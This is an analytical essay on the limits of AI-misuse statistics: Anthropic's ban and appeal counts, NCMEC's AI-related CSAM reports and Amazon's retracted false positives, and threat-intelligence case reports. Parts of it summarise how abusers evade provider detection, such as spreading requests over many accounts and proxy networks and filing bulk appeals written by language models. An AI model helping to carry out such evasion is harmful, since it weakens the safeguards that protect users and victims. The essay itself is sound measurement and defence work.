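Like the reversals under the DSA, the 42,000 overturned bans are a lower bound on the number of mistakes. They amount to 0.37% of all bans in the first half of 2026. Some of the appeals may concern bans from the previous half-year, but there were so many more bans in 2026 that this can't change the percentage much.

People who appeal are not a random sample of banned users, so their overturn rate of 10.6% may not hold for everyone. Applying it to all banned accounts would give about 1.2 million wrongful bans. That figure is too high if fraudsters with thousands of spare accounts rarely appeal, and too low if many innocent users sign up again with another email address instead of appealing, or if reviewers reject appeals that should have succeeded.

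The estimate depends on one unknown number:

wrongful bans = 42,000 / share of wrongly banned users who appeal and win

If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, there were 42,000 wrongful bans. If half did, there were 84,000, and if one in ten did, 420,000. If only one in a hundred did, there were 4.2 million, more than a third of all bans. The estimate of 1.2 million corresponds to a share of 3.5%, which would be the result if wrongly banned users appealed as often as other banned users and always won.

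The overturn rate roughly tripled, from 3.3% to 10.6%. At the old rate, 398,000 appeals would have led to about 13,000 reversals instead of 42,000. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. The mix of bans could also have changed. For example, stricter age checks might produce many quick reversals, because an adult mistaken for a child can easily prove their age with an identity document. I think more mistakes are the most natural explanation, but the appeals data can't rule out the others.

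The number of appeals suggests that either many of the new bans affected people who wanted their accounts back, or operators of bulk-created accounts have started to file appeals in bulk. If all 9.95 million additional bans in 2026 had fallen on fake accounts that their operators then abandoned, the 398,000 appeals would have come from the remaining 1.45 million banned users. That would mean 27% of those users appealed, compared with 3.6% of banned users in the previous half-year. Bulk appeals are hard to rule out because a language model can easily write thousands of plausible ones.

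### Splitting the remainder

Growth in visits left a factor of about 2.1 unexplained. The other factors in the identity for a count multiply together, so many combinations of them could produce that 2.1. The combinations below are invented examples. "Scope" means how much conduct the rules cover, and "misuse" means the share of users who would have broken the old rules.

| Detection and action | Scope of the rules | Bans per misuser | Misuse | Combined change |
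|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2.1 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | × 2.1 |
| unchanged | unchanged | × 2.1 | unchanged | × 2.1 |
| unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | × 2.1 | × 2.1 |
| × 1.2 | × 1.2 | × 1.2 | × 1.2 | × 2.1 |
| × 1.5 | unchanged | × 2 | × 0.7 | × 2.1 |

The published count is identical in these examples, although the share of users who misuse Claude more than doubles, stays the same or falls by 30%. Even exact user numbers from Anthropic wouldn't help much, because they would only replace 2.1 with a more reliable remainder that one could split in just as many ways.

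The data limit how much of the jump a surge in mistaken bans could explain. If bans had grown only in line with visits, they would have totaled about 5.4 million in the first half of 2026, which leaves 6 million to explain. If all 6 million were mistakes, at most 0.7% of the wrongly banned users appealed and won, although 3.5% of all banned users appealed. Wrongly banned users would have to be much less likely to appeal than rightly banned ones, or reviewers would have to reject about four in five valid appeals. Both are possible, but mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the whole 6 million. The data allow no comparable check on changes in detection, the scope of the rules, repeat accounts or misuse.

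### The fall in early 2025

The drop from 1.1 million to 690,000 banned accounts needs an explanation as much as the later jump does. Claude almost certainly didn't lose a third of its users in early 2025, and any growth in users makes the drop harder to explain. Bans per user fell by 37% if the number of users stayed the same and by 58% if it grew by half.

This could mean that fewer people were misusing Claude or that fewer fraud rings were opening accounts in bulk. It could also mean that misusers had learned to avoid detection, or that Anthropic had cleared a backlog of old cases in late 2024. Anthropic offered no explanation in August 2025, and its description of the grounds for a ban had not changed since it published the first figure in February.

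Bans fell by 410,000 from the previous half-year, but appeals fell by only about 1,000. If the other banned users appealed at the same rate in both periods, the extra bans in the earlier period led to almost no appeals, as one would expect if they were bans of throwaway accounts. A few large networks of these accounts might have left, or Anthropic might have blocked them at registration.

But this explanation doesn't fully account for the overturned bans, which fell by a third, from 1,500 to 1,000. Nobody appeals a ban on an abandoned account, so banning more of these accounts wouldn't change the number of bans overturned. Something else must have changed as well, perhaps how strict the reviewers were or what kinds of users appealed.

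### Deterrence and evasion

Misuse and detection affect each other. People who expect a ban may give up or change their methods, and either response can lower the number of bans. Bans would fall by half if half of all misusers stopped, or if all of them continued but learned to halve their chance of detection.

Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns contains several examples of adaptation. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to link. The proxy networks spread their requests over Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single ban could stop them. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A group that reacts this fast to a product launch can presumably react to a new classifier too.

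Evasion can also raise the count. An operator who used to send all requests through one account may spread them over a hundred accounts so that none is active enough to attract attention. If Anthropic finds the whole group, it records a hundred bans instead of one.

For bulk accounts, the number of bans may therefore rise and then fall as enforcement improves. In the example of the 20,000-account network, banning accounts sooner leads to more bans as long as the operator keeps buying replacements. At some point the replacements cost more than the access is worth, so the operator quits or moves to another provider, and bans drop to zero. The count is highest when Anthropic catches accounts quickly but not quickly enough to make the business unprofitable, so a high count could come shortly before the operator quits or leaves.

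### When bans would track misuse

A provider would have to count bans for the same products, on the same grounds and with the same definition of a ban each time before its ban figures could track misuse. If the rules change, it could report bans made on the new grounds separately. It would also need to publish the number of active accounts for the same products and months.

Detection is harder to hold constant, since a provider should keep improving its classifiers. But it could run the old ones alongside the new ones and report how many accounts the old ones would have caught. Even an unchanged classifier becomes less effective as people learn to evade it, so the provider would also need an independent estimate of how much misuse the classifier misses.

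Providers should count accounts that belong to one operator as one case and report the number of accounts separately. To measure mistakes, reviewers could re-examine a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed. Anthropic already has tools for linking coordinated accounts, and checking a few thousand bans would be much less work than reviewing 398,000 appeals.

These estimates don't have to be exact. If the estimated changes in users, detection and bans per misuser were each 10% too low, the true combined change would be about a third larger than estimated. That error is enough to hide a 20% fall in misuse or to make stable misuse look like a rise, but it couldn't explain a 7.9-fold increase in bans if misuse were stable.

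## Checking for false positives: reports of child sexual abuse material

Anthropic's appeals gave only a lower bound on its mistaken bans, because nobody re-examined the bans that users didn't appeal. Amazon, by contrast, reviewed a full year of automated reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), more than a million in total, and concluded that 99.6% were wrong. By then, newspapers and politicians had spent months citing reports from the same source as evidence of a surge in AI-made abuse images.

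### How a report comes about

The legal duty to report CSAM to NCMEC begins only once a company knows about it. In *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, Shehan (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that the law does not require companies to search for the material, or their reports to be prompt, detailed or consistent. The number of reports a company files may therefore depend on how hard it searches, and a company that never looks can lawfully file almost none. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, just over 300 of the more than 2,000 registered companies filed anything in 2025, and five of them filed over three quarters of the 21.3 million reports.

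Changes in the law also affect the number of reports. In 2024 Congress extended the reporting duty to online enticement and child sex trafficking. Platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. Shehan attributes the increase to the new law rather than to a twelvefold rise in trafficking.

Most detection starts with hash matching. NCMEC shares a list of 12.1 million hashes, or file fingerprints, with 78 companies, and its analysts review each file at least three times before adding its hash. A strict hash matches only identical copies, so it misses cropped or compressed versions. Many companies therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when a picture changes slightly. These require a threshold for how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies, but also more innocent pictures that happen to resemble one.

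Hash matching can't find new material, and AI-made images are often new, so OpenAI also runs a classifier on files users upload. The classifier comes from Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection tools. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* says the company reports both uploads of abuse material and requests for it, so a report doesn't imply that ChatGPT produced any.

The company, or more often its software, then fills in NCMEC's form. Since October 2023 the form has included an option to mark files as AI-generated, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. NCMEC's technical documentation defines the mark as a belief that the file contains AI-generated content. In practice companies have used the "Generative AI" checkbox much more loosely, as Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, had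 interviewed AI companies, other platforms and NCMEC with her colleagues. A ticked box could mean any of these:

- a new image that a model made
- a text prompt asking for such an image
- a known abuse photograph that a user uploaded as part of a prompt
- a known abuse photograph that the company found in its training data

Only the first fits the documentation. NCMEC itself understands AI-related exploitation even more broadly. DeLaune (2025), NCMEC's president, told the Senate that it includes sexual chats in which a model plays a child and written guides to grooming. A company can explain what it means in a free-text field, but software that files thousands of reports a day may leave that field empty.

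### From 67,000 reports to 485,000

NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* attributes part of that rise to more AI companies filing reports, and to companies reporting prompts and uploads as well as finished images.

Amazon may already have distorted the 2024 figure. Its AI division, which reports as Amazon AI Services, filed 30,759 reports that year. If it ticked the AI box on all of them, they made up nearly half of the 67,000.

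In July 2025 the New York Times wrote that companies had made 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of that year, including 380,000 from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI. The headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "flooding the internet". A day later the newspaper corrected the article to say that the reports also covered attempts to create such material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction was also wrong, because most of the reports involved neither AI-generated images nor attempts to create them.

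In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) repeated the warning, comparing 6,835 AI-related reports in the first half of 2024 with 440,419 in the first half of 2025. It didn't mention Amazon or explain why the second figure was about 45,000 lower than the one in the New York Times. John Shehan, a senior vice president at NCMEC, said that the statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm". The press release for a Senate bill also cited the New York Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

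In January 2026, Bloomberg explained what the reports were in an article that The Star republished as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. Amazon had been scanning data it had collected to train its AI models, much of it from the public web, and its software reported every file that matched a fingerprint of a known abuse image. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material, and that the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives.

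At least 78% of the reports behind the "flood" therefore involved no AI-made images. Amazon had found old pictures, or images its software misidentified as such, and removed them before training, so the reports weren't evidence of misuse by its customers either.

Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the same day. She argued that Amazon deserved blame for filing useless reports, but that NCMEC designs the form and had known for at least a year that companies meant different things by the checkbox. She wanted NCMEC to correct the public misunderstanding and replace the single box with options that distinguish AI-made images from prompts, uploads and material found in training data.

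NCMEC replied that it had begun modernising its reporting system, which would take several years and allow more detailed reports. It also argued that a better form would have limited effect, because companies decide what to enter. Amazon's reports had contained neither the file nor its fingerprint, and NCMEC had learned of the false positives only the week before.

Both are right about part of the problem. A box for "found in training data" would have prevented the headlines if Amazon had ticked it, but no box would have revealed that nearly all the matches were wrong. Someone had to look at the pictures to discover that, and NCMEC couldn't because it hadn't received them. But NCMEC did know that the reports contained almost nothing, and it could have said so when it published the total.

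### Amazon's review

In April 2026 Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into eight companies' reporting of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Amazon (2026) answered on 22 April that its AI division had filed 1,098,047 reports in 2025. After people reviewed them, Amazon confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and retracted the other 1,093,671.

The retraction reverses the trend in Amazon's total. Across all its businesses, Amazon filed 64,195 reports in 2024 and 1,120,171 in 2025, a 17-fold increase. Without the retracted reports, the 2025 total is 26,500, which is 59% lower than in 2024. That comparison is also uncertain because the 2024 total includes 30,759 reports from the AI division, and Amazon has not announced a similar review of those.

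Nobody outside Amazon has published a check of the review. Amazon has a motive to prefer the smaller number, because a million abuse images in its training data would be far more embarrassing than 4,376. Still, Amazon told Bloomberg about the loose threshold months before it finished counting, and one would expect an error rate of this size from the arithmetic.

### How a tiny error rate produced a million false reports

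Amazon's reports were wrong 99.60% of the time, so the precision of its scan was 0.40%. But its false positive rate, the share of non-abusive material that the scan flagged, was tiny.

Amazon says it scanned "billions" of files without giving an exact number. Suppose it was 5 billion. The false positive rate was then

1,093,671 / 5,000,000,000 ≈ 0.022%

or one innocent file in about 4,600. The confirmed material amounted to one file in about 1.1 million. For each real match, the software had to get past more than a million innocent files, and it wrongly flagged about 250 of them. If Amazon scanned 2 billion files, the error rate was one in about 1,800, and if it scanned 10 billion, one in about 9,100. The 250 false alarms for each real match stay the same.

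The general formula uses the same letters as the identity for a count, applied to files instead of accounts. With p as the share of files that are illegal, d as the detection rate and f as the false positive rate:

precision = p·d / [p·d + (1−p)·f]

The table shows results for the same hypothetical scanner on four collections of a billion files each. The scanner finds 90% of the illegal files and wrongly flags one in 5,000 innocent files.

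| Illegal files | Correct reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 900,000 | 199,800 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90,000 | 199,980 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,000 | 199,998 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 900 | 200,000 | 0.45% |

The same scanner is useful in the first collection but nearly useless in the last. The number of false reports is almost the same across the collections because it depends on how many innocent files the company scans. A company that doubles the amount of training data it checks will therefore roughly double its false reports, even if the new data contain no abuse material.

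Amazon's threshold made sense for cleaning data. A developer loses almost nothing by discarding a million innocent pictures out of 5 billion, and missing an abuse image could be serious. But Amazon also reported the same matches to the authorities, where each false alarm does harm. To reach 90% precision while still finding the 4,376 real files, it could have raised at most 486 false alarms, or about one per 10 million innocent files, a rate few automated tools are likely to achieve.

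Human review is the easier fix. At 30 seconds per file, checking all 1.1 million matches would take about 9,200 hours, or five people working for a year. Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before it reports them, and it includes the file and its source address, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Its count for 2026 will probably be a small fraction of the original count for 2025. To anyone who compares the two without knowing about this change, it will look as if most of the abuse material has disappeared from the web.

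Amazon's error rate can't be applied to other companies, whose thresholds, files and reviewers differ. Those companies also make errors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) records that NCMEC complained to Congress about false positives from Meta's software for detecting users who lie about their age. NCMEC also complained that TikTok and Discord routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation.

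NCMEC also found that over 90% of xAI's reports were originally not "actionable" because they lacked information about the user. An unactionable report may still correctly identify abuse material. All of Amazon's 1.1 million reports were unactionable, including the 4,376 that were correct.

### What the 1.5 million contained

In March 2026, before Amazon's retraction, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gave a total of more than 1.5 million AI-related reports for the whole of 2025 and, for the first time, a breakdown. The same figures were still on NCMEC's page about generative AI in late May, but by mid-August NCMEC had replaced them with a total of "more than 400,000". Every number in the table is a minimum.

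| NCMEC's category | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | not listed |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | 145,000 | 145,000 |
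| Other uses, such as sexual chats | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | 133,000 | 200,000 |
| Sum of these rows | 1.43 million | 397,000 |
| NCMEC's total | 1.5 million | 400,000 |

The original categories fall about 70,000 short of the total, too large a gap to be due to rounding. The revised categories nearly add up because NCMEC raised the "unclear" group by about 67,000. The missing reports were presumably ones whose connection to AI nobody could determine. NCMEC also seems to have removed all of Amazon's reports, not just the retracted ones, since the training-data group would otherwise have grown by 4,376.

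The revision lowers the growth since 2024 from 22-fold to sixfold. Sixfold could be too low, because NCMEC still compares the new total with the old 2024 figure of 67,000, which may include Amazon's 30,759 reports. Removing those too would leave about 36,000 for 2024 and make the increase elevenfold.

For half of the revised total, the only known connection to AI is a ticked box or a similar hint. In June, US Senator Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC to define when a report has a "generative AI nexus" and to separate chatbot conversations from AI-made images.

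The 145,000 reports in the largest specific group are also hard to interpret. In March NCMEC described them as users who "alter or manipulate" abuse files with AI, but its web page has "engage or alter", and the Senate committee's summary has "engage with or alter". Altering a photograph creates new abuse material, while "engaging" with one might only mean uploading an existing picture to a chatbot, which is still a crime. In its annual report, NCMEC adds this group to two others and states that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM. This group makes up four fifths of that total, so how many of the reports involved AI-made material depends largely on what "engage" means.

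Only the group of 7,000 clearly concerns people who made or had AI-generated material. There were more than 7,000 such images, because one report can contain many files, and people also post AI-made images on social media, where the platform may not recognise them. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked just over 11,000. Even if the companies were right every time, they had flagged only about 7% of what NCMEC's staff identified.

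Companies therefore apply the AI label to hundreds of thousands of reports that contain no AI-made pictures, and leave it off most of the AI-made pictures they do report.

A few companies can also determine the trend. xAI filed over 135,000 reports in 2025, and OpenAI filed 75,027 in the first half of that year. If NCMEC classed all of these as AI-related, the two companies account for over half of the revised figure of 400,000, and a new filter at either one could change the national total by tens of thousands.

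An August 2026 report on online child exploitation still used the old figure of 1.5 million after it had been corrected, according to HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge*. The research institute Childlight used the revised figure in November and warned that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge (EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026)).

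### OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports

OpenAI's reports mostly concern what users did, so they are more direct evidence of misuse than Amazon's. OpenAI publishes both the number of reports and the number of items in them, such as images and videos.

| Period | Reports | Items | Items per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
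| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Reports rose 79-fold between the first two periods, but items rose only 23-fold. The average OpenAI report contained more than three items in 2024 and one a year later. If each report had contained as many items as in 2024, OpenAI would have filed about 22,000 reports in early 2025 instead of 75,000.

OpenAI told WIRED why its reports had increased, in *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (Varner, 2025). It said it had invested towards the end of 2024 in its capacity to review and act on cases, that more of its products had started to accept image uploads, and that it had gained users. ChatGPT's weekly users had roughly quadrupled in a year.

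The 79-fold increase is then the product of three factors. Smaller reports account for a factor of about 3.5, user growth for 4, and everything else for the remaining 5.7. That remainder includes image uploads, extra reviewers, and any real change in how often people misuse ChatGPT. OpenAI hasn't published how much each contributed.

Allowing image uploads makes both new misuse and new detection possible. Someone who owned abuse images in 2023 could not give them to a chatbot that accepted only text. Once the chatbot accepted pictures, the same person could commit a new offence by uploading them, and OpenAI could detect it with hash matching. Such a report reveals real misuse of ChatGPT, but it doesn't necessarily mean that more people collect abuse images.

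From 2025 to 2026, OpenAI's reports and items both rose by 69%, so the number of items per report stayed the same. That makes this increase easier to interpret than the first, although users, products and detectors may all have changed again. If the number of ChatGPT users grew by more than 69%, reports per user fell.

Anthropic's series is shorter and changes units. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content for the first half of 2025 and 5,005 for the second. For the first half of 2026, its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 15,079 *reports*. That is a threefold increase over the previous half-year if each report contains one item, as OpenAI's do, or a tenfold increase if each contains 3.4, as OpenAI's did in 2024.

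Hash matching produced 12,614 of the 2026 reports, or 84%. Adding the classifier's finds and the grooming and trafficking cases brings the count to 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't explain the other 254 reports. If the 5,005 items of late 2025 were all hash matches, then hash matches grew about 2.5-fold, less than the 3.7-fold growth in visits to Claude's website over the same period. Reports per visit may therefore have fallen even though the published total tripled.

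Anthropic's bans and child-safety figures also grew at different rates. In late 2025, bans doubled while child-safety figures rose eightfold. In early 2026, bans rose nearly eightfold while child-safety figures tripled. A growing user base would tend to raise both at similar rates, so something more specific must have driven at least one of them in each period.

Hash matches are probably correct more often at these companies than in Amazon's scan, because OpenAI describes using a vetted library and a child-safety team. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many of its reports NCMEC's analysts confirmed or how many the company later retracted. Such a check is most important for classifiers that detect unknown material, because they have no known file to compare with and must estimate, for example, whether a person in a picture is 17 or 19.

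### Is AI-made abuse material increasing anyway?

The Amazon case led some people to the opposite conclusion. Pfefferkorn wrote that there "never was a massive increase" in AI-made abuse material, and that there were very few reports of it. She relied partly on an NCMEC official, who had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". This description is hard to reconcile with the 400,000 reports left after NCMEC removed Amazon's. The official may have meant only reports about training data, since the rest of the interview was about those.

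Better evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts assess suspected abuse images themselves. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% increase compares half a year with a full year, and the IWF found 2.8 times as many images per month as in 2025.

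These figures avoid the two faults of the Amazon reports, because a person has looked at each image and judged it to be AI-made. But they still count only what the IWF found, so more staff, better search tools or a single large forum could raise them. They could also fall as AI images become more realistic, because analysts may mistake more of them for photographs.

The IWF recorded a 26,385% increase in AI-made abuse videos in 2025, but that percentage mainly reflects how few such videos it had found before. A base of 13 videos, for instance, would become about 3,440. The growth is still real and alarming, since nearly two thirds of the material belonged to the most severe legal category.

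eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* cites an IWF statistic with a much smaller increase, over 8,000 reports of AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, up 14% in a year. This figure can't count the same thing as the 4,512 images, because the six-month total would then exceed the twelve-month total. It may combine images with videos, or the press may have attached the wrong period to it.

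Google's data support the same conclusion as the IWF's images. In 30 days, about 5,800 of Google's 53,000 reports (11%) contained files that were probably made by AI. That is almost as many as the 7,000 reports that NCMEC put in its clearest category for all of 2025. However, Google uses software to tag these files, and the tags may be wrong in some cases.

This evidence makes a real increase very likely. The IWF's evidence is consistent with the number of images doubling or tripling each year, but nothing outside the CyberTipline supports the 64-fold rise that NCMEC announced in September 2025.

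Some evidence starts with the victims, so it doesn't depend on detection software or analysts. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-made abuse material in 2024 and 2025. In Britain, hundreds of under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves said the images were fake or manipulated, according to IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*. The number of such reports also depends on how many children know where to report an image, and a child can't always tell whether someone used AI or ordinary editing software.

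## Reading threat-intelligence reports

Threat-intelligence reports are the best public source on how hackers, fraudsters and propagandists use AI. They are a weak source on how many do so, because a provider investigates only some of the misuse it finds and publishes only some of its investigations.

### From a lead to a published case

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a Cambodian fraud network. Following a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI found a coordinated group of ChatGPT accounts and traced it with high confidence to Cambodia, probably to the Poipet area, which is known for scam compounds. The scammers used ChatGPT to invent lovers, investment experts and police officers, translate messages to victims and forge passports. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities, but it did not publish the number of accounts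 or the total losses. It estimated from the scammers' own messages that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets.

OpenAI might never have found this network without WhatsApp's tip. The number of such cases therefore depends partly on how well other companies investigate and how much they share.

Other leads come from a provider's own classifiers and staff, and investigators can uncover a larger operation from a small one. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, OpenAI started with some AI-generated social media posts and found a fake expert institute, whose website contained copied academic work that ChatGPT hadn't written.

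Investigators have to look at patterns because single requests often look innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) places much of the activity in a "gray zone" of tasks such as translating text or modifying code. Some operators are easier to identify. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scam workers in Cambodia who told ChatGPT what they did, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on secret campaigns against dissidents. Published cases probably overrepresent careless users like these relative to malicious users who only ask for translations.

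Investigators then try to work out who is behind the accounts, which is easier if security firms already track the group. In one of the October 2025 cases, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly used for phishing. In another, the language, working hours and topics were all consistent with North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it couldn't independently attribute the activity to them.

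Finally, the provider decides what to publish. Anthropic selects its most notable and novel cases, and an ordinary romance scam isn't novel. The contents page of its September 2026 report gives influence operations about 40 pages and scams and fraud four, but that doesn't mean propagandists outnumber fraudsters among Claude's users.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers only two groups of accounts. One blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. The other attacked US technology policy and had links to a network that spread false claims about OpenAI. OpenAI found no evidence that either campaign had spread much beyond the accounts that ran it. It reported them because of their subject, in which it has an obvious interest.

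### What the companies publish

OpenAI began its series in February 2024. That October, its report *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) counted more than 20 operations disrupted since January. A year later, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) put the total since February 2024 at over 40 networks. Comparing these totals is unreliable because the first covers operations OpenAI disrupted and the second covers those it disrupted *and reported*. Taken at face value, they imply that OpenAI stopped about 20 networks in the first nine months and about 20 in the next twelve, so its pace slowed while ChatGPT's user base grew rapidly.

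The reports have also become shorter, as OpenAI has moved from large collections of cases to single case studies. The June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* had ten cases. The October 2025 and February 2026 editions had seven each, the June 2026 edition had two, and the July and August publications had one each. Because the format changed, this 90% drop in cases per report in little more than a year is not evidence that misuse of ChatGPT fell.

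Anthropic published case reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. Its June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts is the only publication in either company's series designed to measure a trend across hundreds of cases.

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) uses evidence from Google's AI model Gemini, from the group's own research, and from Mandiant, the Google business that helps companies after a security breach. Google can therefore see attacks that used other models, so its cases can't be read as a record of how people misuse Gemini.

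The main claims of the three latest editions would also be hard to combine into a single trend. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) said that attackers were deploying new AI-enabled malware and no longer using AI only for productivity gains. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) again emphasised productivity gains, and in May it described a transition to "industrial-scale" use. All three claims can be true, since each edition highlights different cases.

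Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report surveys cyber threats. The latest edition (Microsoft, 2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026 and finds that AI agents are beginning to automate more of the stages of an attack. It also cites 165 trillion security signals a day, but these come from Microsoft's security business as a whole, so they don't measure the misuse of AI.

The 2025 edition did contain a count of AI use. According to California Insider's *Microsoft*, the company identified more than 200 instances of AI-generated content from hostile states in July 2025, over four times as many as in July 2024. Growth is plausible because such content has become much cheaper to produce. But the figure also depends on how many propaganda outlets Microsoft was watching each month and how well it could recognise AI-made text and pictures.

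### What a collection of cases can prove

A single well-documented case proves that a use exists and can show how it works. In the Cambodian case, one network ran romance, investment and gambling scams at the same time, and used ChatGPT for staff announcements and records of workers' debts as well as for messages to victims. A count of bans would not include these details. One case can also disprove a general claim, for example that nobody can get a model to run most of a cyberattack.

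A reported case also shows the latest date by which a type of misuse could have begun. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* reported the first time Google had identified an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. So someone had done this by May, but others may have done it months earlier without Google noticing.

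Cases can establish a minimum number too, provided that nobody counts the same operation twice. OpenAI reported a Russian operation called "Stop News" in October 2024, reported its return in October 2025, and also put the second case on a page of its own, *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). A reader who counts pages could record three operations. Adding up different companies' cases creates the same problem, because an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 was the work of an actor OpenAI had already banned the year before. (Such overlaps have a use in estimating how many operations nobody has found.)

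The number of cases can't show a trend in misuse, because it depends mostly on how many investigations the company's team can finish. A team that can finish ten in a quarter will publish at most ten cases, whether 50 networks are using the service or 5,000. If the company doubles the team, it may publish 20.

Cases also vary widely in size. One case involved the user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had one ChatGPT account but described a programme with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. Another case, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, was a distillation campaign with more than 15,000 accounts, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

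The Chinese example also shows how little of an operation a provider may see. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI had this evidence only because the same user came back to have the reports edited.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's classifiers and investigators had found the accounts, and the researchers selected them from a larger group because they knew enough about what each one had done. The 832 accounts are a tiny fraction of Anthropic's bans, which totalled 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 alone.

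The researchers wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. The catalogue has 14 broad tactics, such as stealing data, and hundreds of specific techniques. This produced 13,873 observed actions, about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Claude helped 560 accounts write malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving from a compromised computer to others on the same network.

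Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or possible impact. Guru and colleagues add these factors instead of multiplying them as traditional formulas do, so a zero in one doesn't make the whole score zero. Someone who builds working malware gets a substantial score even if Anthropic knows of no victim, and so does a beginner who creates a dangerous program by accident. The researchers stress that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

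The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more people are using AI for cyber operations and that their actions carry higher risk, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), is more careful in places and calls the evidence "consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous.

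The published percentages don't support the claim about the number of higher-risk accounts, because the text doesn't include how many of the 832 accounts fell in each half-year. If more than about 520 came from the first half, the number of higher-risk accounts in the study fell even though their share rose. If the number rose, it would still include only accounts that Anthropic found, banned and understood well.

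### How detection alone could produce the increase

Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers use a service, and that these numbers never change. At first the provider detects 20% of each group, or 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk attackers, so a third of the attackers it knows about are higher-risk. Then it gets better at finding higher-risk attackers and detects 51% of them, while still detecting 20% of the others. It now knows of 200 low-risk and 255 higher-risk attackers, so the higher-risk share has risen to 56%.

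Nobody's behaviour has changed, yet both of the study's conclusions seem to hold. The provider sees 455 attackers instead of 300, and more of them are dangerous.

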